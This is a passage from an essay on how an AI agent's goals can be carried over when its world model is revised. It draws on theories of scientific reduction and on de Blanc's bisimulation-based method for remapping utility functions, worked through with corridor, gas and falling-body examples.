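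It can also be unclear whether a new theory is a successor to an old one. Hartmann's example is high-temperature superconductivity, where some physicists stayed close to the established theory of superconductors and others proposed models that do not reduce to it in any limit. He also discusses the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's view that classical and quantum mechanics apply to separate classes of phenomena. On that view, an agent could keep its classical model for rooms and use a quantum one for atoms, so it would never risk losing its goal about the temperature of a room. Hartmann believes that most physicists instead think quantum mechanics covers classical phenomena too.

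### How much agreement comes for free

An accurate new model has to agree with the old one wherever the old one was accurate. *Egan's Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this would hold even if the laws of physics changed tomorrow, because the old laws would still have worked until then. If this is right, an agent that learns well needs no separate rule to preserve the old model's successes.

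For a goal to carry over, the two models must do more than agree about predictions. The post's author wants a theorem showing that if the data contain a certain pattern, any good model must contain some corresponding structure, such as an embedded copy of the older model. One commenter replies that nothing guarantees a simple mapping between theories, though simple properties will probably carry over. Another imagines a new law of physics that lets anyone fly by saying a certain nonsense word. The old model's confirmed predictions would all still hold, but an agent with goals about traffic or burglary would have much to rethink.

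*Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence* contains a theorem of roughly the kind the post asks for. Suppose an old theory was strongly successful in a domain A, and a new theory with a completely different structure is also successful there. Under certain conditions, the old theory contains an expression e that produced its success, and the new theory contains an expression e* for which "if A, then (e iff e*)" holds. This could help an agent whose goal mentions e, because it could look for e* instead. But the theorem establishes the equivalence only within A, and only for expressions that contributed to the old theory's success. The agent's goal may be about something else.

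### Deriving the old theory

Nagel's older account of how theories succeed one another, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), demands more than agreement in a domain. In what he calls reduction, one theory explains another theory or set of laws, usually from a different field. The old laws must follow logically from the new theory, a condition Nagel calls derivability. If the old laws contain a term that the new theory lacks, scientists first need an assumption that connects it to the new vocabulary, which he calls connectability.

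His main example concerns temperature, which is also the subject of de Blanc's example. The Boyle–Charles law for gases is pV = kT, where p is pressure, V is volume, T is absolute temperature and k is a constant for a given mass of gas. The kinetic theory describes a gas as a large number of tiny, perfectly elastic molecules in motion, and does not mention temperature. From the rate at which the molecules strike the walls of their container, physicists can derive

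pV = 2E/3,

where E measures the molecules' kinetic energy. The gas law follows if they add the assumption that 2E/3 = kT.

An agent told to keep a gas at a certain temperature could restate its goal in terms of molecules by assuming that temperature is proportional to their average kinetic energy. How much it should trust the result depends on what kind of assumption this is. Nagel denies that it follows from the meaning of "temperature", since people can talk sensibly about the temperature of milk without knowing anything about molecules. It could be a convention or a factual hypothesis, depending on how one presents the theory. If this assumption is the theory's only link to anything measurable, no experiment can test it, and physicists have to adopt it as a convention. If the theory is also linked to measurements of viscosity or heat flow, they can calculate the kinetic energy from those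 and check whether it is proportional to temperature.

This is close to the best case for carrying a goal over. If the two models have enough other links, the agent can learn from evidence which molecular states count as warm, and nobody has to decide again what the agent should want.

Two details in Nagel's account matter more for goals than for laws. First, the new term can replace the old one everywhere only if the link between them holds in both directions. Suppose the agent knows only that any gas with a certain kinetic energy is at 20 degrees. It can score gases with that energy, but it doesn't know whether something with no molecules can also be at 20 degrees. Second, people sometimes avoid the need for a link by redefining "temperature" as mean kinetic energy. Nagel points out that they can then derive a sentence that looks like the Boyle–Charles law but has a different meaning. An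 agent could do the same to its goal, keeping the wording but changing what counts as achieving it.

Nagel's account has trouble with old theories that are false, and most are false at least in detail. Paul Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, points out that planets do not move in exact ellipses and that falling bodies do not accelerate at an exactly constant rate. A valid derivation of a false law must have at least one false premise. Sometimes that premise can be a simplifying assumption, such as that the planets have no mass compared with the sun. But a simplifying assumption doesn't help if the things the old theory describes don't exist.

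*Approaches to Reduction* (Schaffner, 1967) offers a more general scheme that includes Nagel's kind of reduction as a special case. According to *Collapse of the New Wave* (Endicott, 1998), Schaffner requires scientists to derive a corrected version of the old theory rather than the old theory itself. The corrected version should be strongly analogous to the original and make similar predictions.

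For a goal, this means replacing each old concept with its corrected version, which is often harmless. But two theories can make nearly the same predictions and still imply very different scores for a goal. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if a certain planet moves in an exact ellipse and 0 otherwise. Under Kepler's astronomy, the agent already scores 1. Under Newton's, the other planets pull this one slightly off course, so the agent scores 0 and has a reason to get rid of them. A designer can avoid this by making the score fall gradually as the orbit departs from an ellipse, but must then design the goal to tolerate small corrections before anyone knows what they are.

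### An image of the old theory inside the new one

Hooker (1981), in *Towards a General Theory of Reduction*, and Paul Churchland proposed that scientists derive only an image of the old theory, stated entirely in the new theory's vocabulary. Suppose an old law is that every J is a K. The new theory might imply, under suitable conditions, that every A is a B. Churchland then pairs A with J and B with K. The pairs show which words to swap to turn the image back into the old theory. They don't imply that an A is a J, or even that there are any Js.

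The philosophical account that most resembles simulation is the one in which the new theory contains an image of the old one. When a new model simulates an old one, part of the new model can reproduce the old one's behavior, and pairing a state of one with a state of the other does not make them the same thing. Unlike a simulation, which either exists or doesn't, an image can be more or less close to the original. Endicott quotes Hooker's conjecture that no actual new theory retains the old one perfectly. If Hooker is right, no real scientific revision would pass a strict simulation test that covered everything in the old theory.

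For Churchland, what happens to the old theory's entities depends on how closely the image matches the old theory. When most of the old principles have close counterparts and the derivation needs no wildly unrealistic assumptions, scientists can identify the old things with the new ones. This is why they can say that visible light is electromagnetic radiation with wavelengths between 0.35 and 0.75 micrometers. When the match is poor, they conclude that the old things never existed, as they did with caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat.

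On this account, a goal about visible light would carry over easily, but a goal about caloric would no longer refer to anything. Mass is a harder case. Patricia Churchland (1982), in *Mind-brain reduction*, explains that mass in classical mechanics is a property an object has by itself, while in special relativity it is a relation between the object and a frame of reference. This makes almost no difference at everyday speeds, but an agent told to gather as much mass as possible could follow the relativistic definition and accelerate what it already has instead of gathering more.

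The agent would need to know how closely the new model must simulate the old one. Patricia Churchland thinks there is no useful formal test for this, and that scientists decide partly by convenience, habit and competition for grants and graduate students. She doesn't think this matters much, because the important question is whether the new theory explains more than the old one. That seems reasonable for science, since two physicists who disagree about whether "mass" still exists can make the same predictions. But for an agent, the decision determines which states have value, so two agents with the same physics and different answers may act differently.

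Endicott argues that the image account is less of an advance than its supporters believe, because it collapses into the classical account once they draw conclusions about which old entities exist. An agent whose goal is about those entities has to draw such conclusions. It can derive the whole image without them, but to score a new state it must know whether an A counts as a J, which is the kind of link Nagel already required.

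The agent also cannot rely on names to match its goal to the new model. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns that scientists may keep a term through a radical change of theory or drop one even though much of the theory behind it continues. He suggests imagining what we would now say if physicists had kept the word "caloric".

### Inheriting the old model's errors

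A strict simulation requirement preserves the old model's mistakes along with its successes. In de Blanc's corridor example, the agent in the old model can get from the left end to the right end in three moves, but the new model has an extra square, so three moves are not enough. To pass the test, the new model would have to allow for a corridor that sometimes has only four squares. Because simulation carries over from one revision to the next, no later model that passes could drop this possibility either.

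One reply is that the agent can keep the false possibility and give it a very low probability. Plain simulation ignores probabilities, so the new model would still meet the requirement. If a probability of zero is allowed, the requirement no longer restricts what the agent believes, although the model may still have to include an old state. If the probability has to be above zero, the agent may act on it when the stakes are large enough. The diamond-making agent did this when it accepted nuclear physics and then devoted itself to the remote chance that carbon atoms were basic after all.

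A better reply is to apply the requirement only to the confirmed domain, as Post does. Suppose the agent has never gone more than two squares from the left end. The new model then needs to match the old one only on runs of up to two moves from there, and both corridors behave alike over that distance. The agent can therefore correct its mistake about the third move. Special relativity also meets the restricted requirement, at least approximately, because nobody had confirmed classical mechanics at speeds close to that of light.

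Hartmann notes that the extent of the confirmed domain is only a conjecture at any given time, and that Post himself accepted that the successful part of a theory may look smaller from the standpoint of its successor. Hartmann therefore doubts that any core lasts forever. An agent that revises its model many times may find that each revision preserves what then seems well confirmed, while the part of its first model that has survived all of them keeps shrinking.

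The more serious difficulty is that goals often concern situations outside the confirmed domain. In the corridor, the agent wants to stand at the right end, but the restricted requirement covers only the first two moves from the left. It therefore permits both the correct revision and one in which the corridor has no right end. This problem is especially likely when the goal is to maximize something, since the agent then has a reason to seek out conditions that nobody has tested.

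Nagel describes a person who understands temperature only as what a mercury thermometer measures. This person may find the phrase "a temperature of fifteen thousand degrees" meaningless, because the thermometer would vaporize well below that temperature. Physicists can extend the concept by using other effects of heat, such as changes in electrical resistance. The extension seems natural because the methods fit together under known laws. If the methods had agreed within the mercury thermometer's range but given different answers at higher temperatures, an agent whose goal was to make something as hot as possible could not have determined from that goal which method to follow.

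Defenders of retention may answer that some losses don't matter. Saunders accepts that an old theory will always contain some theorem or explanation with no exact counterpart in the new one, and argues that deciding which losses are significant takes evaluative judgement. He and Post judge by what matters to physics, such as theoretical unity and features that experience has confirmed without exception. An agent would have to judge by its goal, and the two standards can differ completely. Patricia Churchland recalls that astronomers once believed that a vast sphere enclosed the earth, and that anyone who looked up at night could see it turn. Newton's infinite universe has no such sphere, although the stars still appear to cross the sky every night. An astronomer who wanted to predict the stars' positions would have lost little in the change, but someone who hoped to touch the sphere would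 have found that the new theory contained nothing to touch.

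## Requiring simulation both ways: de Blanc's matching of two models

If the old model simulates the new one, guarantees about every run carry over. If the new model simulates the old one, the outcomes the agent could reach stay possible. A bisimulation preserves both, so it seems the safest requirement. But it is the hardest to satisfy, and none of the three revised door models would meet it.

De Blanc therefore looks for the pair of maps, one in each direction, that brings the two models as close as possible to simulating each other, without requiring an exact match. He then uses one of those maps to pull the utility function back.

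### Two maps and a sum of divergences

De Blanc writes each model as a set of matrices. For each action a, a matrix Tᵃ has one column per state, which lists the probabilities of the next state. Another matrix, A, also has one column per state, which lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in that state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

The map φ is a matrix as well. Its column for a new state x is a probability distribution over old states s, so the new utility is an average of old ones:

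U′(x) = Σₛ φ(s|x) · U(s).

De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they are the same apart from the names of their states, φ should be an isomorphism.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

He defends the third condition by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and therefore the other. This is plausible for two corridors of slightly different lengths, but less plausible for classical and quantum physics, which can predict most of the same sensor readings while describing very different states. The conditions also don't depend on the utility function, so the method would choose the same φ whatever the agent wanted.

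An isomorphism has an inverse, so de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, although it need not be a true inverse of φ. The agent can then use the old model to predict what an action does in the new one by translating its new state with φ, taking the action in the old model, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. In matrix form this prediction is φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ, which should be close to T₁ᵃ. The agent should also be able to use the new model to predict the old one in the same way.

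De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. If p gives an outcome probability 1 and q gives it ½, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If q gives probability zero to an outcome that has positive probability under p, the divergence is infinite. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences between corresponding columns, treating the model's own matrix as the truth and the translated one as the approximation.

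The quantity to minimize has two halves:

- Old predicts new: Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ)
- New predicts old: Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

De Blanc's paper prints φ⁻¹A₀φ in place of the first line's A₀φ, and φA₁φ⁻¹ in place of the second line's A₁φ⁻¹. These must be slips, because the matrices don't fit together. A₀φ gives probabilities for sensor readings, while φ⁻¹ can only translate probabilities for old states. De Blanc's prose describes the intended comparisons, of A₀φ with A₁ and of A₁φ⁻¹ with A₀. The readings need no translation back because both models use the same ones.

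A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asks why de Blanc chose this divergence, given that D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) usually differ. That asymmetry doesn't favour either model here, because swapping the old and new models, along with the two maps, only swaps the two halves of the total and leaves their sum unchanged.

### A corridor with a fifth cell

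De Blanc tested the method on the corridor that turns out to have five cells instead of four. If the agent steps into an end wall, it stays where it is. The old utility function assigns 1 to the right end and 0 to the other cells.

The old model doesn't simulate the new one, because taking three steps right from the left end gives different sensor readings in the two corridors. Both models are deterministic, so the new model doesn't simulate the old one either.

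De Blanc found the approximate match by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making changes that lower the sum. This can get stuck at a pair of maps that no small change improves, even if a better pair exists. He ran the program 10 times and kept the best result. The table shows the resulting φ and the utilities that follow from it, both for his goal and for the different goal of standing in the old third cell.

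| New cell | Old cell under φ | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, which de Blanc considers the most natural answer. He allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might instead stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it expected.

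This was an easy case, though, because the right end is the only place that gives a "right end" reading in both models. An agent with this goal could have used the reading as its goal and had no crisis. The old third cell has no reading of its own, so the method has to choose a new cell for it. It sends an agent that wanted the third cell to the new fourth cell, next to the right end. That would be a mistake if the owner had put a charging point three cells from the left. The old model had no record of whether the owner was counting from the left or the right, since it made no difference in a corridor of four cells.

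De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the two ends, but the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself only about 28% of the time. With the maps he printed, the sum is about 6.9 nats: 5.3 from the old model's predictions of the new one and 1.6 from the new model's predictions of the old.

### Why the direction makes no difference in these models

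The two previous requirements differed because one model could allow steps that the other lacked. In de Blanc's models, adding a possible result of an action lowers the probability of at least one other result, since the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose that in the old model a push opens the door with probability 0.6 and leaves it stuck with probability 0.4. A new model that gives "broken" a probability of 0.1 has to take that 0.1 from "open" or "stuck". The new model simulates the old one if we ignore probabilities, but neither simulates the other once we include them.

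The definition of simulation needs a small change to cover probabilities. Zhang, Hermanns and colleagues (2008), in *Flow Faster*, give the standard version, which uses a "weight function". This is a table that divides the probability of each next state in one model among the next states of the other. Suppose the new model distinguishes doors stuck with rust from doors stuck with a bolt, and both count as partners of the old stuck door. The table for a push could be:

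| | open (0.6) | stuck with rust (0.3) | stuck with a bolt (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **open (0.6)** | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **stuck (0.4)** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each row of the table adds up to the old model's probability for that state, each column adds up to the new model's, and an entry can be positive only if its row and column stand for partner states. M simulates N if partners always have the same label and if, for every action available from a state of N, M has a distribution for the same action that such a table can match to N's. For de Blanc's models, a state's label can be its column of sensor probabilities.

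Now suppose that in both models every action is available in every state and leads to exactly one distribution, whose probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that each model has a single starting state. If a relation R shows that M simulates N, then R read backwards shows that N simulates M:

1. Take any partners n and m, with n from N and m from M. They have the same label, and this doesn't depend on which comes first.
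2. Take any action. Because M simulates N, a table matches N's distribution after that action to a distribution of M's. M has only one distribution for the action, so the table must match that one.
3. Swap the rows and columns of the table. The rows now add up to M's probabilities and the columns to N's, and the positive entries still belong to partners. N can therefore match M's step.
4. The two starting states are partners, so they remain partners when R is read backwards.

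Any simulation between two such models is therefore a bisimulation. In *Probabilistic simulation*, Katoen and Noll (2009) state the same result for Markov chains, which are models of this kind without actions, as long as no state is a dead end. They also note that in a wider class of probabilistic systems, two systems that simulate each other are bisimilar. This is false for plain transition systems, as the chain and the fork showed. *Behavioural Preorders on Stochastic Systems* (2019) proves a similar theorem and compares it to the known result for deterministic transition systems, where an action leads to at most one state.

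This makes an exact test almost useless to an agent that learns from evidence. Two bisimilar models give every sequence of sensor readings the same probability, whatever policy the agent follows. No observation could therefore support the new model over the old one, and the agent would need some other reason to prefer it, such as simplicity. The five-cell corridor fails the test because it makes different predictions from the old model, and the agent adopted it because of those predictions.

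The direction matters again if a model leaves something open, for example by letting its probabilities add up to less than 1. Katoen and Noll treat the missing probability as the chance that the system stops, but an agent could use it for outcomes that its model doesn't describe. Suppose that in the old model the door opens with probability 0.5, sticks with probability 0.4 and does something unspecified with probability 0.1. A new model that assigns this 0.1 to "broken" simulates the old one, because missing probability in the simulated model can match anything. The old model doesn't simulate the new one, because nothing in it matches "broken". Hasuo, in *Generic Forward and Backward Simulations II*, points out that this rule about missing probability is the only asymmetry in the standard definition for Markov chains.

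Simulation can also go only one way when one model lacks some of the other's actions. If the new model lets the agent knock as well as push, and pushing works as before, the new model simulates the old one but the old one doesn't simulate the new one. Zhang and colleagues define a Markov decision process, the usual model for an agent that plans under uncertainty, so that some actions may be unavailable in some states. The proof therefore covers only those processes in which every action is always available.

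A model can also give several distributions for one action without specifying which applies. The old model might give a push a 90% chance of opening the door if the hinge is oiled and a 20% chance if it is rusty, and leave open which is true. A new model in which the hinge is rusty is then a narrowing revision, and the old model simulates it. If the new model instead gives a 55% chance, the old model does not simulate it under the strict definition. Zhang and colleagues describe a looser version that lets the simulating model mix its distributions. Under that version the old model does simulate the new one, because an even mixture of 90% and 20% gives 55%.

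So designers who want a one-way requirement to make a difference have to give the agent models of this more permissive kind or, if they prefer complete probabilities, allow approximate matches, as de Blanc does. His sum still treats the two directions differently in some cases, but not always in a useful way.

### The coloured corridor

Suppose the agent learns that its four-cell corridor is either red or blue. The colour never changes, the sensor can't detect it, and it doesn't affect how the agent moves. The new model has eight states, one for each combination of cell and colour, and still has two actions.

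This revision is harmless. Pairing each old cell with both of its coloured versions gives an exact bisimulation, so the new model passes a simulation test in either direction. The natural φ ignores the colour, so the goal of standing at the right end becomes standing at the right end of a corridor of either colour. For φ⁻¹, the agent can split each old cell evenly between red and blue.

When the new model predicts the old one, these maps introduce no error. The agent starts in an old cell, guesses a colour, takes a step and then forgets the colour. It always arrives in the right cell, so the divergence is zero. The sensor terms are also zero in both halves, because the readings don't depend on colour.

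Predicting the new model from the old one costs more. Suppose the agent is in the second red cell and steps right. In the new model it is now certainly in the third red cell. If it translates its state to the old model first, it loses the colour, and translating back gives the third red cell with probability ½ and the third blue cell with probability ½. The divergence is ln 2. The same thing happens for all eight states and both actions, so the total is

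8 · 2 · ln 2 = 16 ln 2 ≈ 11.1 nats.

An uneven split would be worse. If φ⁻¹ always returned red, the prediction for every blue state would be wrong and the sum would be infinite. Changing φ can't help much either, because a step right can end in only three cells of the old corridor but in six states of the new one, and the same is true of a step left. The old model therefore can't provide enough information to identify the new state, and no pair of maps brings the sum below about 10.4 nats.

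This is more than the 6.9 nats for the five-cell corridor, where the agent had been wrong about the world. Part of the difference arises because the coloured corridor has more states and de Blanc sums the columns instead of averaging them. But the old model's predictions of the next state are also worse on average, at 0.69 nats each for the coloured corridor and 0.53 for the longer one. Adding irrelevant detail can also raise the total without limit. With k colours, the same maps give a total of 8k · ln k nats, which is about 184 for ten colours.

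De Blanc uses the sum to choose maps, so a large minimum does no harm if the maps that achieve it are good. A large minimum becomes a problem if an agent uses the sum as a conservativeness condition and rejects any model that scores above some limit. Such an agent might accept the model with the longer corridor but reject the one with colours.

This happens because de Blanc's criterion requires more than bisimulation. He describes bisimulation as using either model to simulate the other by translating states back and forth. In the usual sense, the old model only has to match the new model's steps with steps of its own, without reconstructing the new state in full. His second and third conditions suggest that his criterion is closer to isomorphism.

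One alternative is to compare the two models on old states. The agent would check whether taking a step in the new model and then translating the result (φT₁ᵃ) agrees with translating first and then taking the step in the old model (T₀ᵃφ). In the coloured corridor they agree exactly. *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (2013) discusses a similar choice in simplifying Markov chains by merging states. One can expand the merged chain back to the original states and compare it with the original chain there, or compare the two after merging. The divergence after expanding is an upper bound on the divergence after merging. For the coloured corridor, expanding gives 11.1 nats and merging gives zero.

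The alternative can't simply replace de Blanc's formula. In the five-cell corridor, a step right from the second cell leads to the third, which his φ divides between the old second and third cells. Translating first and then stepping leads only to the old third cell. If the first of these distributions is treated as the true one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, or at least very large, so the comparison would need a measure that penalizes such mismatches less.

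The agent also can't drop the half in which the old model predicts the new one. The other half depends only on the new states that φ⁻¹ uses and those one step away from them. If the agent discovered a new wing of the building, φ could map most of the new rooms anywhere in the old model without changing the remaining sum.

Research on causal models, which describe which variables cause which others, treats the two concerns separately. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) studies such models at different levels of detail. It distinguishes the consistency of two models from the information lost in moving between them, and proposes measures for trading one off against the other. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) includes an example with an abstraction error of zero and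 an information loss of about 0.37. The coloured corridor is a similar case, because the old model is entirely consistent with the new one but omits the colour. Only consistency matters for a goal that doesn't involve colour.

Revisions that add a new observation cause a different problem. Suppose the door's sensor has a "broken" reading that was impossible in the old model. In the new model, a broken door produces that reading, but A₀φ gives it probability zero whatever φ is. The sum is therefore infinite for every pair of maps, so minimizing it can't help the agent choose between them. If the sensor instead reports only "open" or "not open", the closest match for a broken door is a stuck one, because neither responds to a push. The broken door then gets a utility of 0, even if its owner would much rather have a stuck door than a broken one.

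### Where the map should come from

De Blanc's first condition requires the method to work out φ from the structure of the two models. But the evidence for a new model often suggests a map between them as well. Special relativity, for example, limited velocities to the speed of light and also gave physicists rules for how velocities combine and how acceleration changes them, so they could see how the new velocities related to the old ones.

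The same could be true in the corridor. If the agent discovers the fifth cell by watching builders add it at the left end, it knows that the old third cell is now the fourth. If they add it at the right end, the old third cell is still the third. De Blanc's method gives the same φ in both cases, because the finished corridors have the same structure. It would be strange for an agent to throw this information away. (Structure also can't decide between equally good matches when a model is symmetric.)

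An agent may not always have such a history. If it learned the new model by searching for whatever best predicts its sensor readings, it might not know how the new model's states relate to the old ones. De Blanc's method could still give it a map between them. But when a discovery suggests a map, it makes more sense to start from that map and check it against the structure of the models.

Pulling the utility function back can also give strange results when the new model is more finely divided. Suppose the agent believes that its position on a line is a whole number from 0 to 9 and wants to be as far along as possible, so U(s) = s. It then learns that there are 100 positions, from 0 to 99. The obvious φ sends positions 0 to 9 to the old 0, positions 10 to 19 to the old 1, and so on. The pulled-back utility is flat within each group of ten and jumps by 1 at the start of the next, so an agent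 at position 90 has no reason to continue to 99. Anyone who wanted the agent to go as far as possible would probably have preferred a utility that increases with every step.

De Blanc's φ is stochastic, so the new utility of a position is an average over old utilities, and it can rise gradually if the probabilities in φ change gradually. In the five-cell corridor, for example, if the old cells had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the φ in the table would give the new cells 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

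So the staircase isn't inevitable, but the method doesn't rule it out, because the program selects whichever φ makes the models predict each other best. A smooth utility function is at most a side effect. On the longer line, one step also covers only a tenth of the distance it does in the old model, and de Blanc lists time steps of different sizes among the problems he leaves open.

A more direct remedy is to rank utility functions by plausibility in advance and choose the most plausible one consistent with the old scores. For the line, consistency could mean that the average utility of the ten new positions in each group equals the utility of the old position they came from. The function U′(x) = (x − 4.5)/10 satisfies this and has no jumps. A designer might favour functions that are smooth in this way, that treat symmetrical states alike, or that a short program can compute.

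The designer would have to supply these preferences, since neither the models nor the old utility function contains them. They may also be wrong for a particular goal. Smoothness, for example, suits an agent that wants to go as far as possible along a line, but not one that has to stay on the correct side of a border.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion thinks it is too early to look for specific algorithms, because changing ontologies raises too many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc also suggests an alternative in which the programmers give the agent one large model and specify utilities for only some of its states, leaving the agent to generalize to the rest. The agent would not need a map between two models, but it would still need a rule for extending the utility function.

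## Scientific revisions that contradict the earlier model

In the corridor example, the agent learned about one extra cell, and everything else in its world stayed the same. Scientific revisions are often less orderly, because a new theory may contradict the old one even about phenomena that the old one predicted well.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that if Newton's theory of gravity is correct, Kepler's laws of planetary motion are "necessarily false". If we treat the sun as a fixed point, Kepler's laws imply that a force pulls each planet towards the sun and that no force acts on the sun. But according to Newton, any two bodies attract each other, so the planets also pull on the sun and on one another, and their orbits are not exact ellipses.

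The sun is so much heavier than the planets that Kepler's contemporaries could not have detected their departures from his rules. These departures later became important evidence for Newton's theory. Smith's *Closing the Loop* explains that astronomers turned to them as telescopes improved during the eighteenth century, and that calculations from Newton's theory agreed closely with what they saw. Duhem adds the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers deduced from the motion of Uranus. An agent that accepted only models in exact agreement with Kepler's would have rejected Newton's theory because of the predictions that confirmed it.

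### Feyerabend against consistency and constant meaning

In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), the philosopher Paul Feyerabend used cases like this to attack two principles behind Nagel's account of reduction. Under the consistency condition, a new theory is acceptable in a domain only if it contains, or at least does not contradict, the theories already used there. Meaning invariance requires the old theory's terms to keep their meanings when a new theory explains it.

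Feyerabend begins his case against the consistency condition by noting that theories that contradict one another can all fit the data, because scientists have made only a limited number of observations, each with a margin of error. If two theories share all their confirming observations, the evidence gives no reason to prefer the older one. Rejecting the newer one for contradicting the older one then favours a theory only because it "was there first".

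The condition can also hide the old theory's mistakes. In its strict form, the second law of thermodynamics rules out any machine that keeps turning the heat of its surroundings into work without some other change. A speck suspended in water violates the strict law, because collisions with molecules keep it moving. Nobody could have discovered this by testing the law directly, because they would have had to measure the speck's exact motion and the tiny amounts of heat it exchanged with the water. Physicists discovered it because they had a rival theory, the kinetic theory, which Einstein used to calculate how such specks should move. Jean Perrin then tested the calculation experimentally. The consistency condition would have excluded both the kinetic theory and this test of it.

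These arguments concern what scientists should be free to believe. A defender of a simulation requirement could accept them all, let the agent believe whatever the evidence supports, and apply the requirement only to the model in which the agent states its goal. But the agent would then predict with one model and assign values with another, so it would still need a map between them.

Feyerabend argues that meaning invariance fails because old terms get their meaning partly from principles that the new theory rejects. His main example is impetus. Aristotle taught that every motion needs something to keep it going, and some later thinkers explained the flight of a thrown stone by an inner force, called impetus, that the hand transfers to it. In empty space nothing would use up the impetus, so the stone would continue at a constant speed, as Newton's first law also predicts.

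Feyerabend argues that impetus was not momentum, though both equal mass times velocity. Impetus was supposed to push a moving stone along, whereas momentum is a result of the stone's motion. For a Newtonian, steady motion needs no cause, and the force on a steadily moving stone is zero. A Newtonian therefore can't define impetus, and can't accept "impetus equals momentum" as a factual discovery either, because that would imply that impetus exists.

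A simulation test can miss this disagreement. If the labels record only position and speed, the two models of a stone in empty space are bisimilar. The models then pass the strictest test available, but an agent with the goal of giving a stone as much impetus as possible could still find that impetus doesn't exist in its new physics. If the labels also record impetus, neither model simulates the other, because no Newtonian state can carry the label "impetus 5". The agent could aim for momentum instead, and would probably throw the stone in the same way, but neither version of the test shows that momentum should replace impetus in its goal.

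Feyerabend makes the same argument about temperature, which was close to the best case for Nagel's account. Classical thermodynamics defines the ratio of two temperatures by the heat that an ideal reversible engine absorbs at one and gives off at the other:

T′ : T″ = Q′ : Q″.

Classical thermodynamics defines the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat a reversible engine absorbs at the higher temperature to the heat it gives off at the lower one, and assumes that this ratio doesn't depend on what the engine contains. According to Feyerabend, the definition and the assumption together imply the strict second law, which the kinetic theory contradicts by allowing heat to fluctuate back and forth. Nothing in the kinetic theory has exactly the properties of the old temperature, so he considers Nagel's link between temperature and molecular energy false.

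*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* applies this debate to agents, but classifies heat differently. It counts the molecular theory of heat as an easy case, in which a law connects the old term to the new one. The move from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's is among the hardest, because the agent cannot work out from logic or further data how to reinterpret a term like "mass".

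The right classification depends on the goal. The fluctuations in a roomful of air are far too small to affect a thermostat, so the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees carries over to the kinetic theory. But if the goal is that heat never flows from a colder body to a warmer one, even for an instant, an agent could guarantee it under the strict second law but not under the kinetic theory.

### Falling bodies

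Galileo's physics gives every body falling near the ground the same constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, the acceleration at height h is

g(h) = g₀ · (R / (R + h))²,

where g₀ is its value at the ground and R is the earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres. At low heights it falls by a fraction of about 2h/R, which is 0.03% per kilometre.

Galileo's law of free fall is one of Feyerabend's examples of an old law that scientists can derive from the new theory only with a false premise. To derive it from Newton's theory, they have to assume that gravity is the same at every height.

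If each label records a body's exact height and speed, neither model simulates the other, because each model allows only one way for the body to fall from a given state, and the two ways differ.

Galileo's and Newton's models can still simulate each other approximately. Suppose someone drops a stone from 100 metres in a vacuum. It lands after about 4.5 seconds in both models, but about 60 millionths of a second later in Newton's. When Galileo's stone reaches the ground, Newton's is less than 3 millimetres above it. If paired states may differ by a centimetre in height and a centimetre per second in speed, each model simulates the other for this drop. An agent that has to drop a parcel onto a target can change models without changing its goal.

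Exact simulation carries over from one revision to the next, but small errors, if tolerated, can add up. If ten revisions each stay within a centimetre of the model before, the last model may be ten centimetres from the first.

The two models' predictions also differ more at greater heights. In Galileo's model, anything the agent throws upwards comes back down, but in Newton's, a stone that leaves the earth at more than about 11 kilometres per second never does. An agent that relied on getting its stones back can no longer be sure that it always will, even though both models predict the return of every stone it has thrown so far.

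Precise measurements can also make it unclear what the goal was. In ordinary speech, a body is in free fall when nothing hinders it. Duhem points out that in the physicist's theory, "free fall" means uniformly accelerated motion. If sensitive instruments detect a slight variation in the acceleration, physicists can either revise the theory or decide that the fall was not really free. The experiment doesn't determine which they should do, and Duhem leaves the choice to what he calls "good sense".

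An agent told to let a capsule fall freely would face a similar choice. If free fall means unhindered fall, the agent should let go of the capsule. If it means uniform acceleration, the agent should attach a small rocket to cancel the variation in gravity. Hardly anyone who gave the instruction would want the rocket, but someone using the old model would have had no reason to say so.

### Caloric and warmth

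In the late eighteenth century, many scientists believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. The kinetic theory replaced caloric with the motion of molecules, which friction can produce for as long as the rubbing continues.

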